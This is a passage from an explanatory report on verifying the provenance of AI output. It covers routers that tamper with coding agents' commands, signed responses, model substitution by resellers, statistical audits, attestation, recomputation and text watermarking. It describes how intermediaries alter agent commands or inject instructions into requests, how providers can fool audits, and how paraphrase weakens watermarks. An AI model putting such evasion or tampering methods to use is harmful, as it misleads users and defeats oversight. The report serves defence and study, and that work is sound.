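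Screening looks weaker if tampering is rare. If a router altered one command in a thousand, a screen with these error rates would raise about 75 false alarms for every altered command it caught, and a developer would soon stop reading the alarms. Setting the screen to flag only 1% of harmless commands means it catches just 43.5% of ordinary altered commands and almost no substituted packages. Luo and colleagues got a similar result with other detectors. The altered code in their programming exercises was plausible, so their best detector caught only 30% of the altered exercises while wrongly flagging 5% of the unaltered ones.

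The log helps a firm respond to tampering but does not prevent it. It keeps the request, the response, the router's address, details of the connection and a hash of the response, which is a short code computed from the text that changes completely if any letter changes. After an incident, a firm can use the log to find which sessions went through a bad router and which passwords to replace. Storage is cheap because a million entries take up a little over a gigabyte. Crosley advises removing secrets from requests before logging them and keeping the log where the router cannot reach it. The log would contain the misspelt package name but not the name the model wrote, so it could not show where the misspelling came from.

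### How a signed answer would work

None of these defences can establish that a command came from the model. For that, the provider has to sign the answer before the router receives it. Several groups have published designs for this, which follow roughly the same steps.

1. The developer's machine keeps a hash of its request and sends the request with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
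2. The provider runs the model and writes a short record with the hash of the request it received, the model's name, the hash of the output, the time and the nonce.
3. The provider signs the record with its secret key and attaches the signature to the answer.
4. The router forwards everything. It can read the answer but does not have the secret key.
5. A small program beside the agent computes both hashes again, from the request it sent and the answer it received, and checks the signature with the provider's public key. It lets the agent act only if everything matches.

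In the lodash case, the provider signs the hash of a command that installs lodash. The developer's machine computes the hash of the misspelt command, gets a different result and does not run it. A dishonest operator cannot make a new signature without the secret key. Removing the signature fails if the developer's machine is already set to require one on every answer from this provider. Sending an old signed answer fails because it carries the wrong nonce. The operator can still withhold the answer, but the developer will notice.

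Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c. For request *q* and the executable part of the answer *c*, in session *s* and turn *t*, the provider signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where H is the hash and κ puts the text into a standard form first. The session and turn numbers do the work of the nonce. In their tests, sign-c rejected all 353 altered programming exercises and all 58 altered Django fixes, and it accepted all 694 honest answers in a separate set of agent tasks. It added about 3 milliseconds to answers that typically took almost 18 seconds.

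The hash of the request matters as much as the hash of the answer. Without it, a router could add its own instructions to the developer's request without the developer noticing, and the provider would sign a genuine answer to the altered request. If the routers that reported thousands of extra tokens had added text, the hash of the request the developer sent would have differed from the hash of the request the provider received.

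A signature does not stop the router from reading secrets in a message, so sign-c has an optional second layer that encrypts the message body and leaves only routing details, such as the model's name, in plain text. Xie and colleagues address the same problem by running the router inside attested hardware, where its operator cannot read the traffic.

### Reformatting and streaming

Routers often change an answer's format for harmless reasons. They reorder fields, remove spaces, or translate one provider's format into another's. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* lists hiding such differences among the reasons developers use routers. If the provider signs the exact bytes, any of these changes breaks the signature, and users who see constant false alarms will turn off the check.

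sign-c avoids most of this by signing only the tool calls, in order, and the reason the model stopped. Reordered fields and changed spacing caused no false alarms. Luo and colleagues did not test answers that a router had reassembled from a stream or translated between providers' formats, and translation is the harder case.

The choice also leaves the prose unsigned. This matters little to a developer whose agent runs commands, but a nurse who reads a drug dose in a chat window would get no protection. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole answer, after converting it to a standard form so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature. An authorised intermediary that changes the content, for instance to remove personal details, adds a signed receipt with hashes of the content before and after the change. The receiver decides in advance whose receipts to accept.

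Guan acknowledges that a receipt does not show that a change was proper. If the developer had accepted the router's receipts, the misspelt lodash would have passed with a valid receipt. But the receipt would identify who made the change, which nobody can prove now, and this would be useful to people who mainly want someone to be accountable for the result.

Streaming raises another difficulty, because an answer arrives in pieces and the provider cannot sign the whole before it exists. Guan's solution links the pieces. The chain starts with a hash of the request, and each new piece updates it:

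chain*ᵢ* = H(chain*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ H*ᵢ*)

Here H*ᵢ* is the hash of piece *i* together with its position, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The provider signs the final value. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes every later value, so the final signature no longer matches. If the final signature is missing, the receiver can tell that someone cut the answer short. This matters if, for example, the last sentence was a warning to back up the files first.

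A person can read the text as it arrives and learn at the end whether it was genuine, but an agent should not run a command until the signature covering it has arrived. Guan allows the provider to sign intermediate points, so the agent can verify the first part of a long answer before the rest is finished. This works only if no intermediary has changed the stream. Guan's prototype has been tested on simulated services but not on live traffic.

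### Keys, and old answers sent again

The receiver needs the provider's public key but can't trust a copy that arrives through the router, because a dishonest operator could substitute their own key. Luo and colleagues have the developer's machine fetch the key directly from the provider's website. On a network where all traffic goes through the router, the key comes with the checking program instead, and the developer must get that program from someone other than the router's operator.

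Providers also have to replace keys from time to time. Guan would keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check an old answer. Receivers must decide which signers to trust, because anyone can publish a key and sign with it. Someone who stole a secret key could sign anything until the provider withdrew the key.

*llm_sign*, a small open-source prototype, needs no new keys. The provider signs answers with the key for its website's certificate, and the receiver checks that certificate as a browser would. This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but security engineers generally avoid using one key for two purposes. The key may also be stored on the machines that receive the provider's internet traffic, separate from those that run the model. An attacker who broke into the machines receiving traffic could then sign altered answers.

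Generating and checking nonces also takes extra work, and Guan makes them optional so that existing software keeps working. Without a nonce, a receiver may accept an old answer to an identical request. Identical requests also produce the same hash when there is no nonce, so an outsider who sees the hash of a short request could discover the request by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results.

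### Existing standards and actual use

The web already has a general standard for this, HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9421 in 2024. The sender signs chosen parts of a message, such as the address, certain headers and a hash of the body, and intermediaries may change the rest. According to Guan, a response's signature can also cover parts of the request it answers. But the standard does not specifically handle streamed answers, and a hash of the exact body no longer matches once a router rearranges the fields. Luo and colleagues add that the standard does not by itself stop a router from removing the signature.

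An individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes a way to detect removed signatures, using a method borrowed from email. The provider would list its public keys in a signed register and declare through its own domain whether it signs every response. If it does, a missing signature would count as a warning. The signature would cover the model's identifier, the provider's identity, the time and the exact bytes of the answer, so a router that reformatted the answer would invalidate it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply IETF endorsement.

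Some providers already attach signatures to part of their output. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns a signature with the reasoning blocks that precede an answer. When the developer's software sends a block back in a later turn, Anthropic uses the signature to confirm that nobody has changed it. Developers get no public key, so they can't check the signature themselves. This signature would not expose the changed package name.

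No major provider appears to sign whole responses in a way that customers can verify. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, Crosley wrote in October that such signatures were still missing, and Wu and colleagues wrote in November that the ordinary router services they tested did not support them.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle to adoption than the three milliseconds that signing adds to each answer. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a defence must give users, routers and providers each a reason to adopt it, and proposes introducing protections in stages that bring some immediate benefit. A provider may see little gain in protecting people who buy access to its models through an unauthorised reseller. An honest router would gain more, because signatures would let it prove that it doesn't alter answers.

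For now, a developer can avoid these router attacks by connecting directly to the provider, but loses the convenience or savings of using a router. Neither a direct connection nor a signature proves which model produced the answer, because the model name in a signed record is only the provider's claim.

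## Did the named model produce the answer, and can that be proved?

A signed answer may name the wrong model, or name the right model when it is not running properly. A customer can now often detect, for a few cents, that a service has replaced one model with another, if a trusted copy is available for comparison. Proving that a particular answer came from a particular model is much harder. It usually requires the provider's cooperation, and researchers have mostly tried it on models far smaller than the leading ones.

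An answer labelled with a model's name may not be what that model would normally produce. A reseller may have swapped or compressed the model, the provider's own software may have corrupted the output, or someone inside the company may have changed the hidden instructions.

### Resellers that swap the model

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known proprietary models. These sellers use their own accounts with the provider, do not disclose where their answers come from, and serve countries that the provider excludes. The paper identifies 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, so mislabelled models may have affected published results as well as customers.

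They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 combinations. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed because the answers looked more like another model's. In three more cases the named model was the best match, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

To measure LLMmap's error rate, the researchers also ran it on six control services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged services running the named model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, an audit of 24 services that all ran the named model would wrongly flag less than one on average, so chance errors are unlikely to explain eleven failures. But a live service may add instructions or settings that the control services lacked.

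The evidence is weaker on which model was used instead. At two services, LLMmap identified the model offered as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its score on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one. A model that small would probably have done far worse. LLMmap can only match a service to models on its list, so the real substitute may not have been on it.

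A correct match does not guarantee accurate answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model but cut its step-by-step reasoning short to save money. Higher prices were not associated with better accuracy, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a connection.

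The problem also affects services that do not hide their suppliers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways and found that some silently substituted one model for another. They also found conversations in which the model lost earlier details, and bills that did not match the published prices.

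A service can also keep the model but compress it. Quantisation stores a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers.

### Faults in the provider's own software

Buying directly from the provider avoids the reseller, but some risks remain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

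One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one request misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

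Another fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on one type of server. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The last fault was in the step that picks the most probable next tokens. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this, and a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes made it return completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed that workaround in late August. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and whether the bug appeared depended on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests was affected by this fault or by the stray characters.

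Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one and said it would run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems.

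The company also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its customers, who had been complaining since early August, could not have checked this, because from outside a fault looks much like a deliberate downgrade. A signature would not have helped, since the named model was running throughout, as far as the postmortem shows.

### The change to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is the instructions a company places before each user's message. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used for its replies on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies.

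xAI announced several remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, since whoever made this change had got round the existing process. A team would also watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

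xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. The account of an unauthorised change therefore rests on the company's word.

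Publishing the prompt lets outsiders criticise the instructions and compare Grok's behaviour with them. But a file on GitHub does not prove that the live system uses the same text. According to xAI, only the prompt had changed, so a check of the model's parameters would have found nothing wrong.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A customer who cannot see inside a service can still test it statistically. The customer collects many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

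Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential version of this test. They sent the same prompts to both sources, for example a request to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They then measured the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character. Let P and P′ be two answers from the trusted copy and Q and Q′ two from the service, all to the same prompt. The distance between the sources is

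D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers are as similar across the two sets as within each set, and D is close to zero.

D also varies by chance. To find out by how much, the auditor can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two sets and recalculate D. If the original D is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest service.

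In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose parameters Meta had published. Eleven differed from Meta's version. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a setting implemented incorrectly. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and say that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

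*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat many such tests. Asking a model its name is unreliable, because a system prompt can instruct it to give a different one. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling four models from their quantised versions. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions, send them to the named model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

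Mixing answers from the named model and a quantised one also hides the substitution. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when the quantised model supplied only a fifth of the answers. This result depends largely on how many answers the auditor collects.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor checks whether a service has substituted a cheaper model by repeatedly asking it to pick a number from one to ten. The auditor knows from long testing that the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of its answers. The cheaper model picks it in 40%. The auditor accuses the service only if 7 comes up so rarely that an honest service would produce so few at most one time in twenty. The chance of catching the substitution is as follows.

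| Answers collected | Cheaper model gives every answer | Cheaper model gives one answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 84% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 4,200 | Almost 100% | 84% |

If a service answers 7 with probability p, the share of 7s in n answers typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving this random error takes four times as many answers. When the cheaper model handles one request in ten, the service answers 7 58% of the time instead of 60%. This gap is a tenth of what it would be if the cheaper model handled every request, so the auditor needs nearly a hundred times as many answers to detect it equally well.

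Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built an audit from questions of this kind. They asked a service five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compared the counts with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For each question they calculated

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

which grows as the two sets of counts move apart. They combined the five results in a way that keeps one revealing question from being diluted by four uninformative ones. For the four models in their cost analysis, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when a service was either honest or replaced the model completely. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

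In simulations, Miao and colleagues also estimated what share of the answers came from a substitute model. When half the answers were replaced, their estimates were typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and by 3 points with 200. They have not yet tried this on a live service that mixes models.

An auditor needs far fewer answers if the substitute sometimes gives a telltale answer that the genuine model never gives. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the probability that it gives a telltale answer. The chance of seeing none in m requests is (1 − εq)^m. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs roughly

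m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If one request in ten goes to the substitute and half of the substitute's answers identify it, about 60 requests give a 95% chance of detecting it. The earlier example needed thousands of requests because both models often picked 7, so no single answer identified the substitute.

Real models rarely differ so much that one gives answers the other never would. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers and strings and look for answers that are rare for the genuine model. Before contacting the suspect service, they calculate how many requests they need. Their audit caught substitutes that handled 30% of the requests 85% of the time on average, and it accused 1.7% of honest services. These figures cover only pairs of models that earlier tests had shown to be different enough.

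*API-TAIL (2026)*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for model substitution using ordinary requests, which a provider would find harder to recognise as an audit. The auditor runs the named model on their own machine, calculates how probable each returned answer is under that model, and counts the very improbable ones. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It almost never did so, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. The method also needs the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude.

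### Honest services that fail the test

A statistical audit measures whether answers differ, but they can differ even when the named model produced them. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of services that were running the named model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed 1% or fewer after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in a structured data format. A reseller who added such an instruction for convenience would appear to have substituted another model.

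Differences between honest hosts are also common. In live tests by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model gave measurably different answers, which the researchers attribute to quantisation and low-level software. Most of these pairs would fail a strict definition of "the same model", including some whose customers have no grounds for complaint.

Researchers have tried two ways to reduce false accusations. *AgentProv (2026)* tests which tool a model chooses in a given situation, because a provider's system prompt changes the wording of an answer more easily than the choice of tool. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models tested. *API-TAIL* allows for shifts that affect all the answers together, and sets its alarm level using a range of legitimate settings. On 26 services that its authors had classed as honest, it raised a false alarm in at most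 6.9% of audits.

An audit of this kind cannot establish the source of a single answer, such as the command to install lodash that the developer receives. It measures the service's average behaviour during the test, and the reseller may change suppliers the next day. A result of "no difference found" may also mean only that the auditor collected too few answers to detect one.

### Attestation

Proof that the named model produced a particular answer has to come from the machine that computed it. With attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. If the fingerprint also covers the model's parameters, a provider cannot load a smaller model undetected.

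Cai and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Protection reduced tokens per second by 15% when the chip handled one request, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. The first token took 9 to 16% longer to arrive. A busy commercial service would be closer to the 64-request case, so speed is a minor obstacle for a model of this size. The test does not establish how much protection would slow a model spread over many chips, as the largest ones are.

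The user must trust the chip maker instead of the provider's word, and must know which software and parameters the fingerprint represents. For an open model, anyone can calculate the fingerprint from the published files. A company with a closed model could publish only the fingerprint. Users could then confirm that the model had not changed, but an independent party would have to test the attested model before users could link it to any benchmark score.

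Attestation also needs to cover the system prompt. If the attested software reads its prompt from an unprotected file, someone could alter the prompt, as happened with Grok, without changing the fingerprint.

### Recomputation

A verifier who has the same model can instead repeat the calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this.

1. While the provider's model generates an answer, the software saves the largest numbers in the model's last internal layer at regular intervals.
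2. It packs them into a short code, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and sends this with the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the complete prompt and answer through their own copy of the model and calculates the same internal numbers.
4. The verifier accepts the answer if the two sets of numbers are close enough.

Checking is faster than generating, because a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2 (2025)*, which describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on computers belonging to many people, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The organisers used TOPLOC to confirm that participants had run the right model, and penalised those whose results failed the check.

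The verifier cannot require identical numbers, because computers round the results of their calculations and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bf16, in which neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. The order of addition varies with the chip, the software version and how the work is divided. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own machine, always taking the most probable token, the answers never matched exactly.

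An ordinary hash would therefore reject honest work. Ong and colleagues compare only the largest internal numbers, which rounding affects least, and allow small deviations. In experiments on three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method accepted every honest answer, even across different chips, and caught every change of model, prompt or number format. Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, and a provider who knows the limits could look for a cheaper model that stays within them.

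Matching internal numbers also do not show that the named model chose the tokens. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the named model once over the finished text to make the code. The organisers of INTELLECT-2 therefore separately checked how participants had selected tokens.

The verifier needs the model's parameters and the user's prompt, which suits open models. The maker of a closed model would have to give both to an auditor that it and its customers trust.

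### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for such an auditor, because it lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those parameters and the user's prompt lead to the stated result. The user relies on the mathematics and on the software that checks the proof. Rounding causes no disputes, because the proof system specifies the exact arithmetic.

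The main obstacle is the computing time a proof takes. The provider has to rewrite the whole model as elementary arithmetic steps, which rules out the fast software that companies normally use and can make the answers worse. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs about a quarter of an hour to prove one calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model. They multiply that time by the number of tokens to estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take more than three weeks. If a provider can prove a finished answer in a single pass, much as TOPLOC checks one, the proof would take far less time. But even a quarter of an hour is too long for a chat or a coding agent.

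Proving only a few answers would take less computation than proving them all. Suppose a provider cheats on one answer in ten, and a verifier demands proof for one in a hundred, chosen at random after the provider has sent and committed to its answers. Each answer then has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider. Over 3,000 answers, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, with 30 proofs. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *IMMACULATE* and report that it reduces a service's throughput by less than 1%. Such checks can deter a provider that wants to keep its customers, but the 2,970 unchecked answers still have no proof.

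| Method | What the user must trust | Measured cost | Model size in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and the published fingerprint | Under 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second | 8 billion parameters |
| Recomputation | A verifier with the parameters and the prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one fast pass through the model | About 8 to 32 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | About a quarter of an hour per calculation | 13 billion |

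The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and companies usually keep the sizes of their closed models secret. Attestation looks like the most practical method for such models because it adds little overhead and does not require the provider to reveal the parameters. It still depends on the provider, and in 2025 Cai and colleagues named adoption as the main barrier.

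### A proven source can still be wrong

Proof that a named model produced an answer does not show that the answer is true. If the model itself wrote a harmful package name or a wrong drug dose, all three kinds of proof would still be valid, as a signature would.

Proof also does not rule out faults like Anthropic's. If Anthropic had approved and published the fingerprint of the faulty software, its servers would have passed attestation while inserting Thai characters into English answers. A verifier that recomputes the answers with correctly working software is more likely to expose such errors, because it does not use the provider's copy of the software.

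Proof of which model produced an answer lets the receiver apply what others have learned about that model. With such proof, a hospital that has tested a model on its own cases can be sure that the same model is now answering, and not a cheaper one under the same name. Few customers have that assurance today, and anyone who insisted on it for every serious use would have to give up most commercial services or run an open model on their own machines.

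## Can a text carry a lasting mark of its machine origin?

A signed answer protects the developer who requested it, but the signature is lost once somebody pastes the text into an email or a web page. A mark in the wording can survive copying and light editing if the passage is long enough and could have been worded in many ways. It rarely survives a full rewrite, and it is very weak in code. European Union (EU) law has nevertheless required AI companies to mark their models' output since August 2026. The largest companies have begun to comply, but the public still has no effective way to check a text for most of these marks.

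Companies mark machine-generated text by attaching signed records to files and by embedding watermarks in the wording. A record can hold many details, while a watermark normally shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved.

### Records attached to files

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Each record, called a manifest, lists statements about the file, such as which software made it, when, and whether a model generated the content. One statement is a hash of the content. The company that made the file signs a summary of all the statements. If someone later edits the file in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the file carries a record of these edits.

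A program checks the hash and signature much as it would for a signed answer, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted organisations. But if somebody deletes the manifest, the file shows no sign that it ever had one.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches C2PA records to images and other supported files. Any C2PA tool can read these records, which show only that Claude made or processed the file. OpenAI also uses C2PA, but warns that people can remove the record and that uploads, screenshots and changes of format can destroy it.

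Plain text is harder to label because a chat message or an email has no place for a manifest. A PDF does, but a paragraph copied from it loses the manifest. Recent versions of the C2PA specification describe a way to store a manifest inside plain text as invisible characters. Some programs keep these characters and others delete them, and retyping the text loses them. Users may also dislike them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025 and suspected secret marking, although OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Anthropic deliberately adds no hidden characters to Claude's text. The remaining place for a mark is the choice of words.

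### The green-list watermark

Researchers at the University of Maryland published the best-known early method in "A Watermark for Large Language Models" (2023). It works as follows.

1. Before the model picks a token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens is γ, often one half.
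3. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount δ.
4. It draws a token from the adjusted probabilities, then makes a new split for the next one.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each of coming next. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, a δ of 1 raises the chance of "overcast" to 73%. The colours may be reversed after a different word, so readers see no preference for either. If the model gives one word a 99.9% chance, the same δ changes almost nothing.

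The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recreates every split and counts the green tokens. In a passage of T tokens with no watermark, about γT of them should be green by chance. If the passage contains s green tokens, the detector calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one.

Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Without a watermark it should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 128, then

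z = (128 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 28 / 7.07 ≈ 3.96

Chance alone would produce a count this high in roughly one unmarked passage in 20,000. A 50-token passage with the same 64% share of green tokens has a z of only 1.98, and about one unmarked passage in thirty would score at least that high by chance. For a fixed green share, z grows with the square root of the length.

The calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss. A text that repeats one phrase many times breaks this assumption, because the same toss counts each time. Detectors can avoid the problem by counting each repeated combination of tokens only once.

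The green list slightly changes the model's probabilities, which slightly lowers the quality of its text. Nemecek and colleagues describe the measured loss in quality for prose as modest. For code, they cite a study in which marking every token reduced the share of programs that passed their tests, and marking only the less predictable tokens mostly restored it.

### SynthID-Text and the Gemini trial

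Google DeepMind found a way to watermark text without favouring any word overall. It published the method, SynthID-Text, in Nature in 2024, after putting it into Gemini, and Anthropic now uses a version of it for Claude. The software holds a tournament between candidate tokens instead of raising some tokens' scores in the model. It draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score. The software compares candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances to the next round, which uses new scores. The winner becomes the next token. The detector checks a text by recomputing the scores of its tokens and averaging them.

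A tournament with one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1 is enough to show where the signal comes from. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so its average score is 3/4. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose, and the average is 1/2. Let C be the chance that both draws produce the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. The winner's average score is then

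1/2 + (1 − C)/4

When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the average is 0.625. When one token has a probability of 99%, the average is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice of word.

The key is as likely to favour "grey" as "overcast", so in this configuration any single response is as probable as it would be without a watermark. But Nemecek and colleagues explain that, with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, and that software can partly correct this by varying the starting point. Google also published a stronger configuration that changes the probabilities and is easier to detect.

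Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text in nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial is good evidence that ordinary users do not notice the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues object that Google ran the trial alone, reported only totals and used the configuration that leaves each response's probabilities unchanged anyway.

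### Short and predictable text

Nemecek and colleagues tested how well a detector finds the mark, using the public SynthID-Text code on two open models and setting the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. OpenAI reported tests of its watermark, textGrain, at the same false-alarm rate. textGrain's developers set how much of the unpredictability in the model's word choices to use for the mark. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New*, Desmarais quotes Xiang Li, who helped write textGrain's technical report, comparing this unpredictability to "a kind of money".

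| Watermark and test | Found in 200 tokens | Found in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text on Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain, in OpenAI's tests | About 80% | About 95% |

Two hundred tokens is about 150 words. The rows do not show that textGrain is twice as good, because the models and questions differed. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest detector rather than the trained one that Google also released. OpenAI's figures come from subjects such as psychology, where a writer can phrase most things in several ways. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that detection was much lower for mathematics.

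The watermark was close to useless for code. Given one marked and one unmarked sample, a detector should always score the marked one higher, and guessing would be right half the time. In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector was right 55% of the time on one model and 57% on the other. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most were also short. In the running example, the command that installs lodash has almost no words the model could vary, so a watermark could not show where the command came from.

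When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the loudest complaint was that it would spoil generated code. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but real loss. The watermark therefore does little harm to code, though it is also little help in identifying the code's source. Prose quality barely changed on either model, and changing the random seed without a watermark affected it about as much.

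These results apply to two fairly small models running public software. Anthropic has not disclosed how strong its watermark is or how predictable a token must be to go unmarked, and nobody outside the company can compare marked and unmarked answers from Claude.

### Edits, paraphrase and translation

OpenAI's tests also show that editing weakens the mark. In a separate set of 400-token passages, the detector identified about 92% of the passages before any edits. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced this to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

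The fall is steep because each token's score depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word affects several positions. If a score depends on k preceding tokens and an editor changes a share r of all tokens at random, the share of scores that remains intact is

(1 − r)^(k+1)

With r = 0.25 and k = 1, as in the green-list example, 56% remain. The surplus of green tokens shrinks from 28 to about 16, and z falls from 3.96 to 2.2, which is too low for a confident verdict. With k = 4, only 24% remain.

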